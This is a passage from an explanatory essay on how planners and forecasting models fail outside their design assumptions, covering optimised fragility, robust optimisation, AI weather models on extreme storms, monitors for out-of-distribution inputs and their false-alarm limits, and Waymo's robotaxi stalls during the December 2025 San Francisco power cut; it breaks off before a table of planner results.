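A gradual failure can be harder to notice than a sudden one. At $p = 0.05$ the advice is already wrong, with an expected cost of 115, yet there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 flights in a row will get through the gap, and the planner would then seem to work. If $p$ had jumped to 0.9, the problem would probably have shown up on the first or second flight.

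### When the advice does jump

A planner that took $p$ into account would switch from the east route to the west route at $p = 1/30$. Its advice would change abruptly there, but the expected cost would not, because it is 110 for both routes at that point. A switch does harm when the model leaves out more of one option's cost than of the other's.

Suppose $p$ stays at 0.2 and a headwind has raised the displayed cost of the eastern route to 111, so the planner recommends west, at 110. The wind then eases a little, the displayed cost of the eastern route falls to 109, and the planner switches to east. The real expected cost of that route, including the storm risk, is 169. A change of 2 in the displayed cost has made the result 59 worse. The result really does jump between neighbouring situations, by an amount that depends on how much the omitted costs of the two routes differ.

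Hard limits also cause sudden failures. Some limits are physical, as when a 3.85-metre lorry passes under a 3.9-metre bridge and a 3.95-metre lorry hits it. Others exist only in the program, such as the zero-turbulence limit in Case 3. A penalty that rose with the amount of turbulence would have kept the sensible western route in the comparison.

Optimisation can bring a plan closer to a physical limit by removing slack. An aircraft with fuel for an extra hour can make a 50-minute detour and arrive late. If a program cuts the reserve to 45 minutes because no detour in its model exceeds 40, the same detour will make the aircraft run out of fuel before it lands.

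### Highly optimized tolerance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle built a formal account of this effect in 1999. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a model forest on a square grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns the tree it hits, along with every tree connected to it. The yield is

$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle,$$

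where $\rho$ is the share of sites planted and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share burnt.

If trees are scattered at random on a large grid, the yield rises with density until about 59 per cent of sites are filled, when a single connected cluster spreads across the whole forest. Above that density, fires are larger and the yield falls towards zero. A designer can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used a procedure that added one tree at a time wherever it raised the expected yield most, and it reached yields above 0.9 on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. The firebreaks enclosed small patches of trees where sparks were likely and large patches where sparks were rare, because a firebreak where sparks are rare saves few trees on average.

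This forest copes very well with the sparks it was designed for, but it has weaknesses that a random forest lacks. One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire into the next patch. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the forest, the large patches burn more often than the small ones.

A smaller example shows how much the forest gains and loses. Suppose 100 trees stand in a row, and 90 per cent of sparks fall on the left half. Seven firebreaks, one of them at the midpoint, divide the row into eight patches. The best design has six patches on the left and two on the right, and loses 10 trees per spark on average. Four patches on each side would lose 12.5. If a share $q$ of the sparks falls on the right, the average losses are

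$$L_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{50(1-q)}{6} + \frac{50q}{2}, \qquad L_{\text{even}} = 12.5.$$

The tuned row is better until $q$ reaches 0.25. If the pattern reverses and 90 per cent of sparks fall on the right, it loses 23.3 trees per spark, nearly twice as many as the even row. Tuning makes the average loss rise more steeply as $q$ grows, but the rise is still a straight line, with no sudden jump. The abrupt change is in the damage from a single fire on the right, which now destroys 25 trees instead of 12.5.

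Highly optimized tolerance therefore supports the claim that if a designer optimises harder against one set of hazards, a different set can do more damage. Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is not meant as a realistic model of any particular system. They point to similar fragility in power grids and computer networks but do not measure it. They also found that fire sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a generalised version of the model yields this law only if one first assumes other power laws. This objection does not affect the finding of fragility, and Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of their forest.

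*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves the forest model analytically and then makes the designer averse to large losses. This designer settles for less than the maximum yield, with fewer trees and more barriers, which makes disastrously large fires far less likely.

### Paying for a softer edge

Engineers have a general method for backing off, called robust optimisation. The designer lists a set $U$ of conditions that a plan should survive, and the program looks for the plan $x$ with the lowest worst-case cost:

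$$\min_x \; \max_{u \in U} \; C(x,u).$$

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that the method describes uncertainty by a set and needs no probabilities. In the storm example, $U$ contains an open gap and a closed one. The worst case is 400 for the eastern route and 110 for the western one, so the program recommends the western route.

Flying west costs 10 more on every flight when the gap stays open. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines the "price of robustness", a term from Bertsimas and Sim, as this kind of loss in the scenario the designer expects. If the gap closes on only 1 per cent of flights, flying west costs 7 more on average, but no flight costs 400. In the row of trees, the even design is the robust one. It loses 2.5 more trees per spark under the expected pattern, but its average loss doesn't depend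 on which half the sparks hit.

The cost of robustness depends on how much the designer puts into $U$. *Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units* (2015) tested robust schedules for heating plants on a simulated winter day with peak demand. More cautious schedules earned less profit on average, and beyond a certain point they no longer reduced the worst heat shortfall. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), which studies local bodies that buy electricity, found that moderate protection against price swings added little to the cost of the initial portfolio.

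Robust optimisation makes failure less abrupt only for hazards included in $U$. If $U$ omits a possible airspace closure that would add 300 to the western route, the robust planner sends every aircraft along that route.

### Weather models without strong storms

Weather forecasting allows a much larger test, because researchers can compare millions of forecasts with what happened. Forecast errors also carry over into the plans of any decision aid that treats forecasts as fact. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. Learned models train on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model.

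Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a situation outside a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps, and removed every training sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. As a control, they trained other copies on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong storms. Including the full dataset and two regional variants, they trained 25 copies on five datasets.

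They then tested the copies on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which they treated as Category 5. The copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. Forecasts from the copies trained without strong storms followed the real storm for about a day, until it neared 988 hPa. Intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started after the storm had already passed the threshold, the model predicted it would weaken.

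This seems to be a limit on the storm strength the model can forecast, and the error grows steadily from zero beyond that limit, as in the storm-gap example. A model that cannot forecast pressures below 980 hPa is right about a storm of 985 hPa, wrong by 10 hPa about one of 970 and wrong by 30 hPa about one of 950. A yes-or-no decision based on the forecast may still fail abruptly, because an evacuation planned for Category 5 does not happen if the forecast stays at Category 3.

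The failure was also silent. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the team ran 255 forecasts using varied starting conditions and five trained copies of the model. None showed a storm below 980 hPa, so the spread of the forecasts did not indicate the danger. The model still predicted storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as the version trained on all the data. A forecaster who judged it by any of these would have had no reason to distrust its predictions of storm strength.

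How far a situation lies outside the training data is hard to judge from a single number, such as pressure. The reduced data still contained pressures below 988 hPa from cyclones outside the tropics, but these storms work differently and did not help the model. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When the researchers removed only the strong tropical cyclones of the Western Pacific, the model forecast intensification for all 13 test storms there and did about as well as the fully trained version on three of them.

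### Record-breaking weather

FourCastNet is an early model, and one experiment on cyclones isn't enough to establish how learned models behave in general. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined three newer models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted by grid cell and time.

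Most of the learned models beat HRES, the leading European physical model, across all weather, but HRES was better on records at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in training. These models output a single temperature with no estimate of its uncertainty. They also tended to err on the same events, so a forecaster who compared several of them might have seen them agree when all were too low.

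Two later studies dispute the idea of a cap. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which falls short when the outcome is extreme. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an average of 38°C for many days, and the actual temperatures scatter around it with a standard deviation of one degree. On the days that exceed 39°C, the forecast is too low by 1.5 degrees on average. On those that exceed 40°C, it is too low by 2.4. The error grows as the selected days become more extreme, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. HRES is a single physical simulation and does not average in this way, so selecting extreme days favours it.

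Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem. They also compared cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record* and found that the temperature ranking could reverse depending on which dataset they used as the truth. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset.

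Ensembles provide a better test of silence. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. If five of 50 members exceed the existing record, the user sees a risk of about 10 per cent. If the record is broken and no member had exceeded it, the failure was silent. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the temperature in a heat record over land in 2022 was higher than every member forecast. This happened in 39 to 45 per cent of records for the European physical ensemble, and in 9 to 21 per cent for two learned ones. On these records, the average forecast was typically off by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for the physical ensemble and 1.4 to 2.9 for the learned ones.

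The physical model, whose equations have no special boundary at a record, thus failed silently more often. Its forecasts were too cold and too close together. A simple statistical correction based on its past errors cut the share of complete misses to between 9 and 16 per cent. All the systems did worse at weather stations, where 50 to 52 per cent of records were above every member of the learned ensembles and 62 to 63 per cent were above every member of the physical one. This is partly because a forecast covers a whole grid cell and a station measures only one spot.

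Wessel and colleagues studied one variable over one year and defined records relative to 1979 to 2017. At least one of their learned models seems to have been trained on data up to 2021, so some of those records may not have exceeded its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues set the boundary for records at 2021. In two-day forecasts, four learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physical one on heat records, and 55 to 62 per cent better on thresholds two local standard deviations beyond the record.

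These scores count false alarms as well as misses, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the records that did occur, WeatherNext 2, one of the four, was 3 per cent worse than the physical ensemble, and at the most extreme threshold it was 18 per cent worse. Only 28 heat observations reached that threshold, so the evidence is thin either way. The results are still some evidence against a general collapse when weather breaks local records. A record in one place may also be ordinary weather in another, which makes it a milder departure than the one Sun and colleagues created by removing strong cyclones everywhere.

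Cyclones remain difficult to forecast even for models trained on strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 storms. The best ensemble located about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025 more accurately than the physical ensemble did, but it underestimated peak winds. Missing examples cannot fully explain this error, and ERA5 itself makes cyclone winds too weak. As with FourCastNet, a good track forecast did not guarantee a good intensity forecast.

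### How much of the claim holds

A decision aid is certain to fail silently only when a condition omitted from its model leaves no trace in its inputs. This is true of any program, learned or written by hand, and the storm gap is an example. FourCastNet gave no warning for a different reason. When researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, the storm's strength was evident in the input, but the model had no component that compared the input with that data. This does not show that such a component would work reliably.

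A sharp drop in performance between similar situations requires a further condition, such as a small change that makes the aid switch to an option with much larger drawbacks that the model omits, or a plan with no slack left before a physical limit. Without such a condition, performance can decline gradually, as it did in the storm-gap example and apparently in FourCastNet. A sharp drop over time also requires the world to change quickly, or a slow change to reach a point where such a drop occurs.

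A single disaster need not mean that the advice was bad. If a planner's model correctly gave the gap a 2 per cent chance of closing on each flight, the planner would be right to recommend east, at an expected cost of 106, even though one flight in 50 would cost 400.

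## Whether a monitor can detect that the model no longer fits

FourCastNet lacked a *monitor*, a separate component that raises an alarm when the assumptions of a planner or forecasting model seem to have failed. The alerts that Layton and colleagues proposed for risky flight routes would have been simple monitors. Engineers have since built several other types, which differ mainly in the information they need.

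### Limits and predictions

A range check needs only a list of the conditions for which the designers built the aid. If each input $x_i$ should lie between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the monitor raises an alarm when

$$x_i < a_i \;\text{ or }\; x_i > b_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that may at first drive itself on highways only in daylight and clear weather. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" to new bacteria came from a similar check, which used a list of names instead of a range. The cholera case passed MYCIN's check because every entry was valid. A range check also tests each value separately, so it misses dangerous combinations of ordinary values. Rain and a temperature of −3°C are each within a route planner's range, but together they can cover the road with ice.

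A residual check needs a prediction and a later observation to compare with it. If the planner predicts $\hat y$, the observed value is $y$, and ordinary errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the monitor raises an alarm when

$$|y - \hat y| > k\sigma.$$

The designer chooses $k$. If errors are independent and normally distributed, setting $k$ to 3 gives a false alarm on 0.27 per cent of checks, or about ten an hour for a monitor that checks once a second. Setting $k$ to 5 would reduce this to about one in 480 hours, but a departure would then have to cause a much larger error to trigger an alarm.

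To detect slow changes, a monitor needs to use errors from a longer period. If a route planner's arrival times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes and a new bus lane adds 3 minutes to every trip, a single trip has only about a 1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold at $k=3$. The average error over 50 trips has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 minutes, so a monitor that tracks this average would almost certainly detect the same delay.

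*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses a fast statistical test to compare a robot's observations with its model's predictions. A poor match triggers a new assessment of the robot's chances of finishing its task. The method produced reports on the robot's competence during a simulated delivery task. However, if the new assessment relies on the same faulty model, the supervisor may learn that something has changed but not how serious it is.

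### Checking assumptions one by one

Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a more demanding method, assumption-alignment tracking. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, and *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) generalises it. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's algorithms and write a small program, called a checker, for each one.

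In one of their studies, a simulated robot with an overhead camera had to reach its charger within a time limit. The mapping software assumed that the robot was blue, the charger was red and nothing else had those colours. The path planner assumed that nothing but the robot moved. The controller assumed that the robot went straight when told to. About 20 checkers tested these and similar assumptions while the robot drove. The monitor then worked as follows:

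1. It smoothed each checker's results over time, so that one noisy camera image would not dominate.
2. It compared the current set of results with sets from earlier runs and picked the most similar ones.
3. For each similar run $j$, it looked up a ratio $\eta_j$, the time the robot had actually needed from that point divided by the time the planner had expected.
4. It predicted a total time $\hat T_j = t + \eta_j C$, where $t$ is the time already spent and $C$ is the planner's estimate of the time remaining.
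5. It gave the more similar runs more weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The estimated probability of success was the total weight of the runs for which $\hat T_j$ fell within the limit.

In a hypothetical run, 60 seconds have passed, the planner predicts another 100, and the limit is 220. Three similar runs have ratios of actual to predicted time of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted totals are therefore 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the probability of success is 0.8. The planner alone would have predicted 160 seconds and shown no sign of risk.

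Cao and colleagues report that the method predicted performance accurately in this study and two others, one of which used a real robot that arranged coloured blocks. In the charger study, they disturbed the camera image and the wheels, and used 82 runs for training and 82 for testing. The test runs took place in new mazes but had the same kinds of disturbance as the training runs. The results are therefore good evidence that the monitor can recognise known kinds of problem in new places, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise kinds nobody anticipated.

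The researchers acknowledge that designers can easily miss an assumption. Even in this small simulated world, they listed the camera's position and angle as assumptions but did not include a checker for them. As a backup, they added progress checkers, which measured the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it had covered. These can detect when a robot gets stuck for an unlisted reason, because it stops approaching its charger. Progress checkers would not have helped the pilots in Case 3, because an aircraft heading for a gap between two storms makes normal progress until the gap closes.

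Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that a sophisticated agent may rest on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, too many to capture and validate. They propose a complementary method in which the machine analyses its own decision-making model to judge how well it is likely to perform. Designers then don't have to write a checker for every assumption, but the machine's judgement can miss factors that the model omits. For example, a flight planner with no variable for forecast error would probably rate the eastern route in Case 3 highly.

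### Learning from corrections

A competence-aware system, the subject of the paper by Basich and colleagues, learns its limits from a person who approves, rejects or overrides its actions. The system has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the next, the machine must get approval before acting. Above that, it acts while a person watches and can take over, and at the highest it acts alone. In simplified form, the level for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

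$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l} \; q(s,a,l),$$

where $q$ is the expected cost of completing the task if the machine acts at level $l$. This cost includes the person's time and depends on how the person is likely to respond. For example, if a request for approval costs one minute and a failed attempt costs 20, acting alone is cheaper whenever the chance of failure is below 5 per cent. The machine also has to respect limits set by its designers. As *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) specifies, its plan never uses a level of autonomy that is not allowed in that situation.

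Basich and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that delivered packages across a campus. The robot had to cross roads and go through doors, some of which it was not allowed to open. In its first run it requested approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. By run 150 it requested none, performing 87.5 per cent of actions alone and leaving the rest to a person. It needed about 275 responses from the person to reach that point.

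The method can respond even when its model lacks a relevant feature. In the researchers' example, a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and it cannot tell the two types apart. A person who correctly approves only push doors will seem to the robot to be answering at random. The robot then settles for a low level of autonomy, which is inefficient but safe. Its supervisor might also infer from the erratic pattern that the model needs another variable.

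Once the robot acts alone, though, nobody corrects it. If a builder rehangs a push door so it must be pulled, the robot may keep relying on approvals it received months earlier. The proof that the system reaches the right level of autonomy assumes that the person's responses eventually follow a stable pattern and that the robot's abilities stay fixed. It also defines competence partly by what the person will allow, so a supervisor who overlooks a danger can teach the robot to overlook it too.

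### Distance from the training data

A learned planner has no written list of assumptions, so its monitor often compares new inputs with the training data. One out-of-distribution score is the average distance from an input $x$ to its $k$ nearest training examples,

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert,$$

with an alarm when $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, use such a distance to check another monitor. Assumption-alignment tracking predicts success from similar earlier runs, so its prediction deserves less trust when even the nearest runs are far away. The second check estimates whether the first one is right.

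It is hard to decide what makes a new case near to the training cases. If Sun and colleagues had given FourCastNet a monitor that compared only pressures, it would have matched a Category 5 cyclone with storms outside the tropics, even though those storms did not help the model forecast one. A monitor that compared everything in an image might instead raise a false alarm at a lorry because it was purple. Designers have to choose features that matter to the advice, so they need some idea of what could go wrong.

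Some monitors use probability instead of distance and raise an alarm when an input is improbable under a model of the training data. Such a monitor can miss an input that is very unlike the training data. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, because each of the 40 tails makes a sequence less probable by a factor of 1.5. Sequences with about 60 heads dominate the training data only because there are so many of them. A monitor that flagged only improbable sequences would therefore pass 100 heads, even though that result is a strong reason to suspect a broken coin.

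A monitor is more useful if it can also show which part of an input is unfamiliar, because an unknown object in the road matters more to a driver than one in a shop window. The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* argues that a learned system should at least be able to identify the parts of a scene it does not understand.

### Conformal prediction

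All these monitors need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing one with a mathematical guarantee, and it can also put honest margins around a planner's predictions. For a route planner it starts with $n$ past trips that played no part in training. Let $s_i$ be the size of the planner's error on trip $i$. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new trips, sort the errors and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Then, for a new trip with predicted time $\hat y$ and actual time $y$,

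$$P\big(\hat y - q \le y \le \hat y + q\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 past trips and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 7 minutes, a prediction of 30 minutes becomes an interval from 23 to 37 minutes. The guarantee doesn't depend on which planner is used or how its errors are distributed, but a bad planner produces wide intervals.

The proof assumes that the past trips and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ties aside. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of ranking among the smallest 90, in which case it is no larger than $q$.

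A departure from the design model can break this assumption. If the underpass floods for the first time on the day of the new trip, that trip is not exchangeable with the 99 earlier trips on dry roads. The screen still shows an interval of 23 to 37 minutes with 90 per cent coverage, but the true chance of arriving within it may be close to zero. Some variants widen the interval after each miss until long-run coverage recovers, but they cannot respond to the flood until a driver has failed to arrive within the interval.

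The guarantee can also hold while the planner fails every time conditions depart from its model. Suppose floods affect 1 per cent of trips, in the past data as well as now. If the interval is right on 91 per cent of ordinary trips and on none of the flooded ones, its overall coverage is still just over 90 per cent. A user who takes 90 per cent as the chance that the interval is right for today's trip will be badly misled if that trip is flooded.

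Engineers can turn the method into an alarm by replacing the errors with a score that is available in advance, such as distance from the training data. The monitor compares the new score $s$ with the $n$ earlier scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever $p \le 0.05$, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, assuming exchangeability. This bound is useful for ordinary cases, but it does not determine how many departures the alarm will catch, which depends on whether departures have unusual scores.

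### What a monitor cannot learn

Some departures have no unusual score of any kind. Let $X$ stand for everything the monitor can read when the aid gives its advice. If $X$ has the same distribution in a departure as in ordinary cases, then every rule that uses only $X$ satisfies

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{departure}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{ordinary case}).$$

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would catch 5 per cent of these departures from the model, which is no better than picking trips at random. This applies to the lorry and the low bridge if nothing records the clearance. A residual check may detect that the lorry has not arrived, and the warning could protect the next driver. Adding a sensor changes $X$ and can remove this limit, but somebody first has to realise that clearance matters.

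Even when a departure from the design model leaves a trace, a monitor that learns from ordinary cases has no examples of such departures to learn from. Zhen Fang and colleagues published theorems about this problem in 2022, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) develops the theory. The learner trains on examples from familiar classes. At test time, a share $\alpha$ of cases comes from an unknown distribution, and the learner must reject these while classifying the rest correctly. The task is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every combination of distributions under consideration.

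Fang derives a condition that any learnable problem must meet. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of a rule $h$ on familiar cases, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on unfamiliar ones, and $R_\alpha(h)$ its error on the mixture. The condition is

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

A single rule must be able to do as well on both cases that fit the model and cases that don't as two specialised rules could do separately. Suppose a monitor sees only whether a road is empty. Roads are empty on quiet Sundays and also when police have closed them because of a wildfire. The monitor should accept the empty roads on Sundays and reject them during wildfires, but no rule can do both because the roads look the same to it. The best compromise depends on how common wildfires are, which the monitor can't learn from training data that contain none.

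Several impossibility theorems follow from this condition. Fang finds that some of their assumptions may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that can learn to handle every possible departure, but not one that recognises flooded roads, if flooded roads look different from dry ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection is sometimes unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The paper also relaxes the definition of learning. The strict definition requires one number of training examples to suffice for every distribution under consideration, while the relaxed one lets the number depend on the distribution. Several cases that were unlearnable then become learnable, and the paper gives algorithms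 for the learnable cases. But the amount of data needed may depend on departures nobody has seen, so a designer may not know when the monitor has enough.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms when departures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 cases are departures, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of them while raising a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary cases. It produces about 48 true alarms and 498 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases are departures, $d$ is the share of departures caught and $f$ is the false-alarm rate,

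$$P(\text{departure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Raising the threshold makes each alarm more credible, but the monitor then misses more departures. The table shows the size of both effects, assuming that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary cases and one for departures.

| False-alarm rate | Departures caught (of 50) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
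|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 498 | 9% |
| 1% | 42 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 10 | 74% |

With the 5 per cent setting, there is a 16 per cent chance that a user's first 20 alarms will all be false. A user who then starts ignoring alarms gets no benefit from the monitor's 95 per cent catch rate. The designer might still prefer that setting if checking takes little effort. Someone has to investigate about 545 alarms to find 48 departures, so checking is worthwhile if missing a departure is more than about 11.5 times as bad as having to do a check, assuming that the check reveals the problem. A physician can easily spare a minute's thought to avoid a fatal prescription, but a driver may not want to stop and study a map to avoid a ten-minute delay.

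Requiring two monitors to agree would help a great deal if they made independent mistakes. Two monitors with the original rates would both catch 90 per cent of departures and both give a false alarm in 0.25 per cent of ordinary cases, so about 64 per cent of their joint alarms would be right. But monitors that read the same sensors will often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

These calculations also assume that alarms arrive one at a time. A single change in the world can set off hundreds of monitors at once, and people then have to respond to every alarm.

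### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo was running driverless taxis in the city. Its cars send a request to a person when their software is uncertain, so the power cut was a large real-world test of this kind of monitor, although the cars, like the Gigaflow policy, are not decision aids.

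The cars mostly recognised the problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests a "confirmation check" from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) adds that staff verify whether it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and that the car waits for their answer, which usually comes promptly.

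The arrangement worked for the first hours. At about 5 PM, according to the filing, requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

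Waymo's staff were also hard to reach by phone. The head of the city's emergency department testified that her staff called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, The Voice of San Francisco reports. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

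SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. The filing lists 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals, according to the filing. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which agrees with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals.

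Accounts also disagree about the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also says the power cut knocked out cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. Both problems may have occurred, but they call for different remedies. More staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car whose request never reached them.

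At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo revealed that it had about 70 remote assistants for its whole fleet. In a hypothetical case where each assistant answers one request a minute, the team can handle 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait more than four minutes. The remote team has become saturated, in Woods's terms, even though each car's monitor may be working as before.

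The arrangement therefore had its own design model, which did not allow for many cars needing help for the same reason. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, suggests that gridlock of this kind may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

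Waymo has since added a monitor for the missing condition, which triggers an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This should prevent the same overload, but it also means fewer human checks at dark intersections where the car's own judgement is wrong. Waymo has not published figures on how often that happens.

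Both changes deal with a departure that has already occurred. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide rules covering major events and emergencies in July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo had to stop driving on California freeways in November after what it called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". After the power cut, Koopman had argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block the streets and cut the cars off from remote staff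 all at once. An alert that counts requests about dark signals would then miss the disconnected cars, because they could not send any.

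## Whether learned planners have a clearer or murkier boundary

Cao and colleagues could write their checkers because designers could list the assumptions built into a robot, but a neural driving policy or a large language model comes with no such list.

For a user, a boundary is clear if someone can predict which situations the aid will get wrong before relying on it. A written model has an advantage because people can read it and see what it leaves out, as McCarthy did with MYCIN.

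One advantage of learned planners is that engineers can test them on thousands of situations without knowing how they work. If a planner passes $n$ independent test cases without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.1 per cent for 3,000 cases. Another advantage is that a learned planner may account for factors that nobody encoded, such as the low bridges and floods mentioned in a language model's training text.

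The argument from testing is weaker than it looks, because the bound holds only for situations drawn from the same mixture as the test cases, and engineers can test an explicit-model planner just as often. The two types of planner differ more in what engineers can infer from a test about untested cases. If a written rule gets a car past one blocked lane, an engineer can read the rule and work out which other blocked lanes it covers. With a learned planner, the engineer needs some other guide, such as how hard the case is for a person or how long the plan has to be. Much of the evidence on learned planners bears on whether any such guide works.

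### Eighty unusual traffic scenes

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) compared both types of planner on the same unusual cases. Its benchmark, interPlan, contains 80 simulated scenes based on nuPlan recordings. The researchers added construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and badly parked vehicles to 50 of the scenes, and changed the destination in the other 30 so that the car had to change lanes. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving. A planner scored zero on a scene if it caused a collision or got stuck behind an obstacle.

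The table shows five of the eight planners. The last two columns cover only the lane-change scenes.

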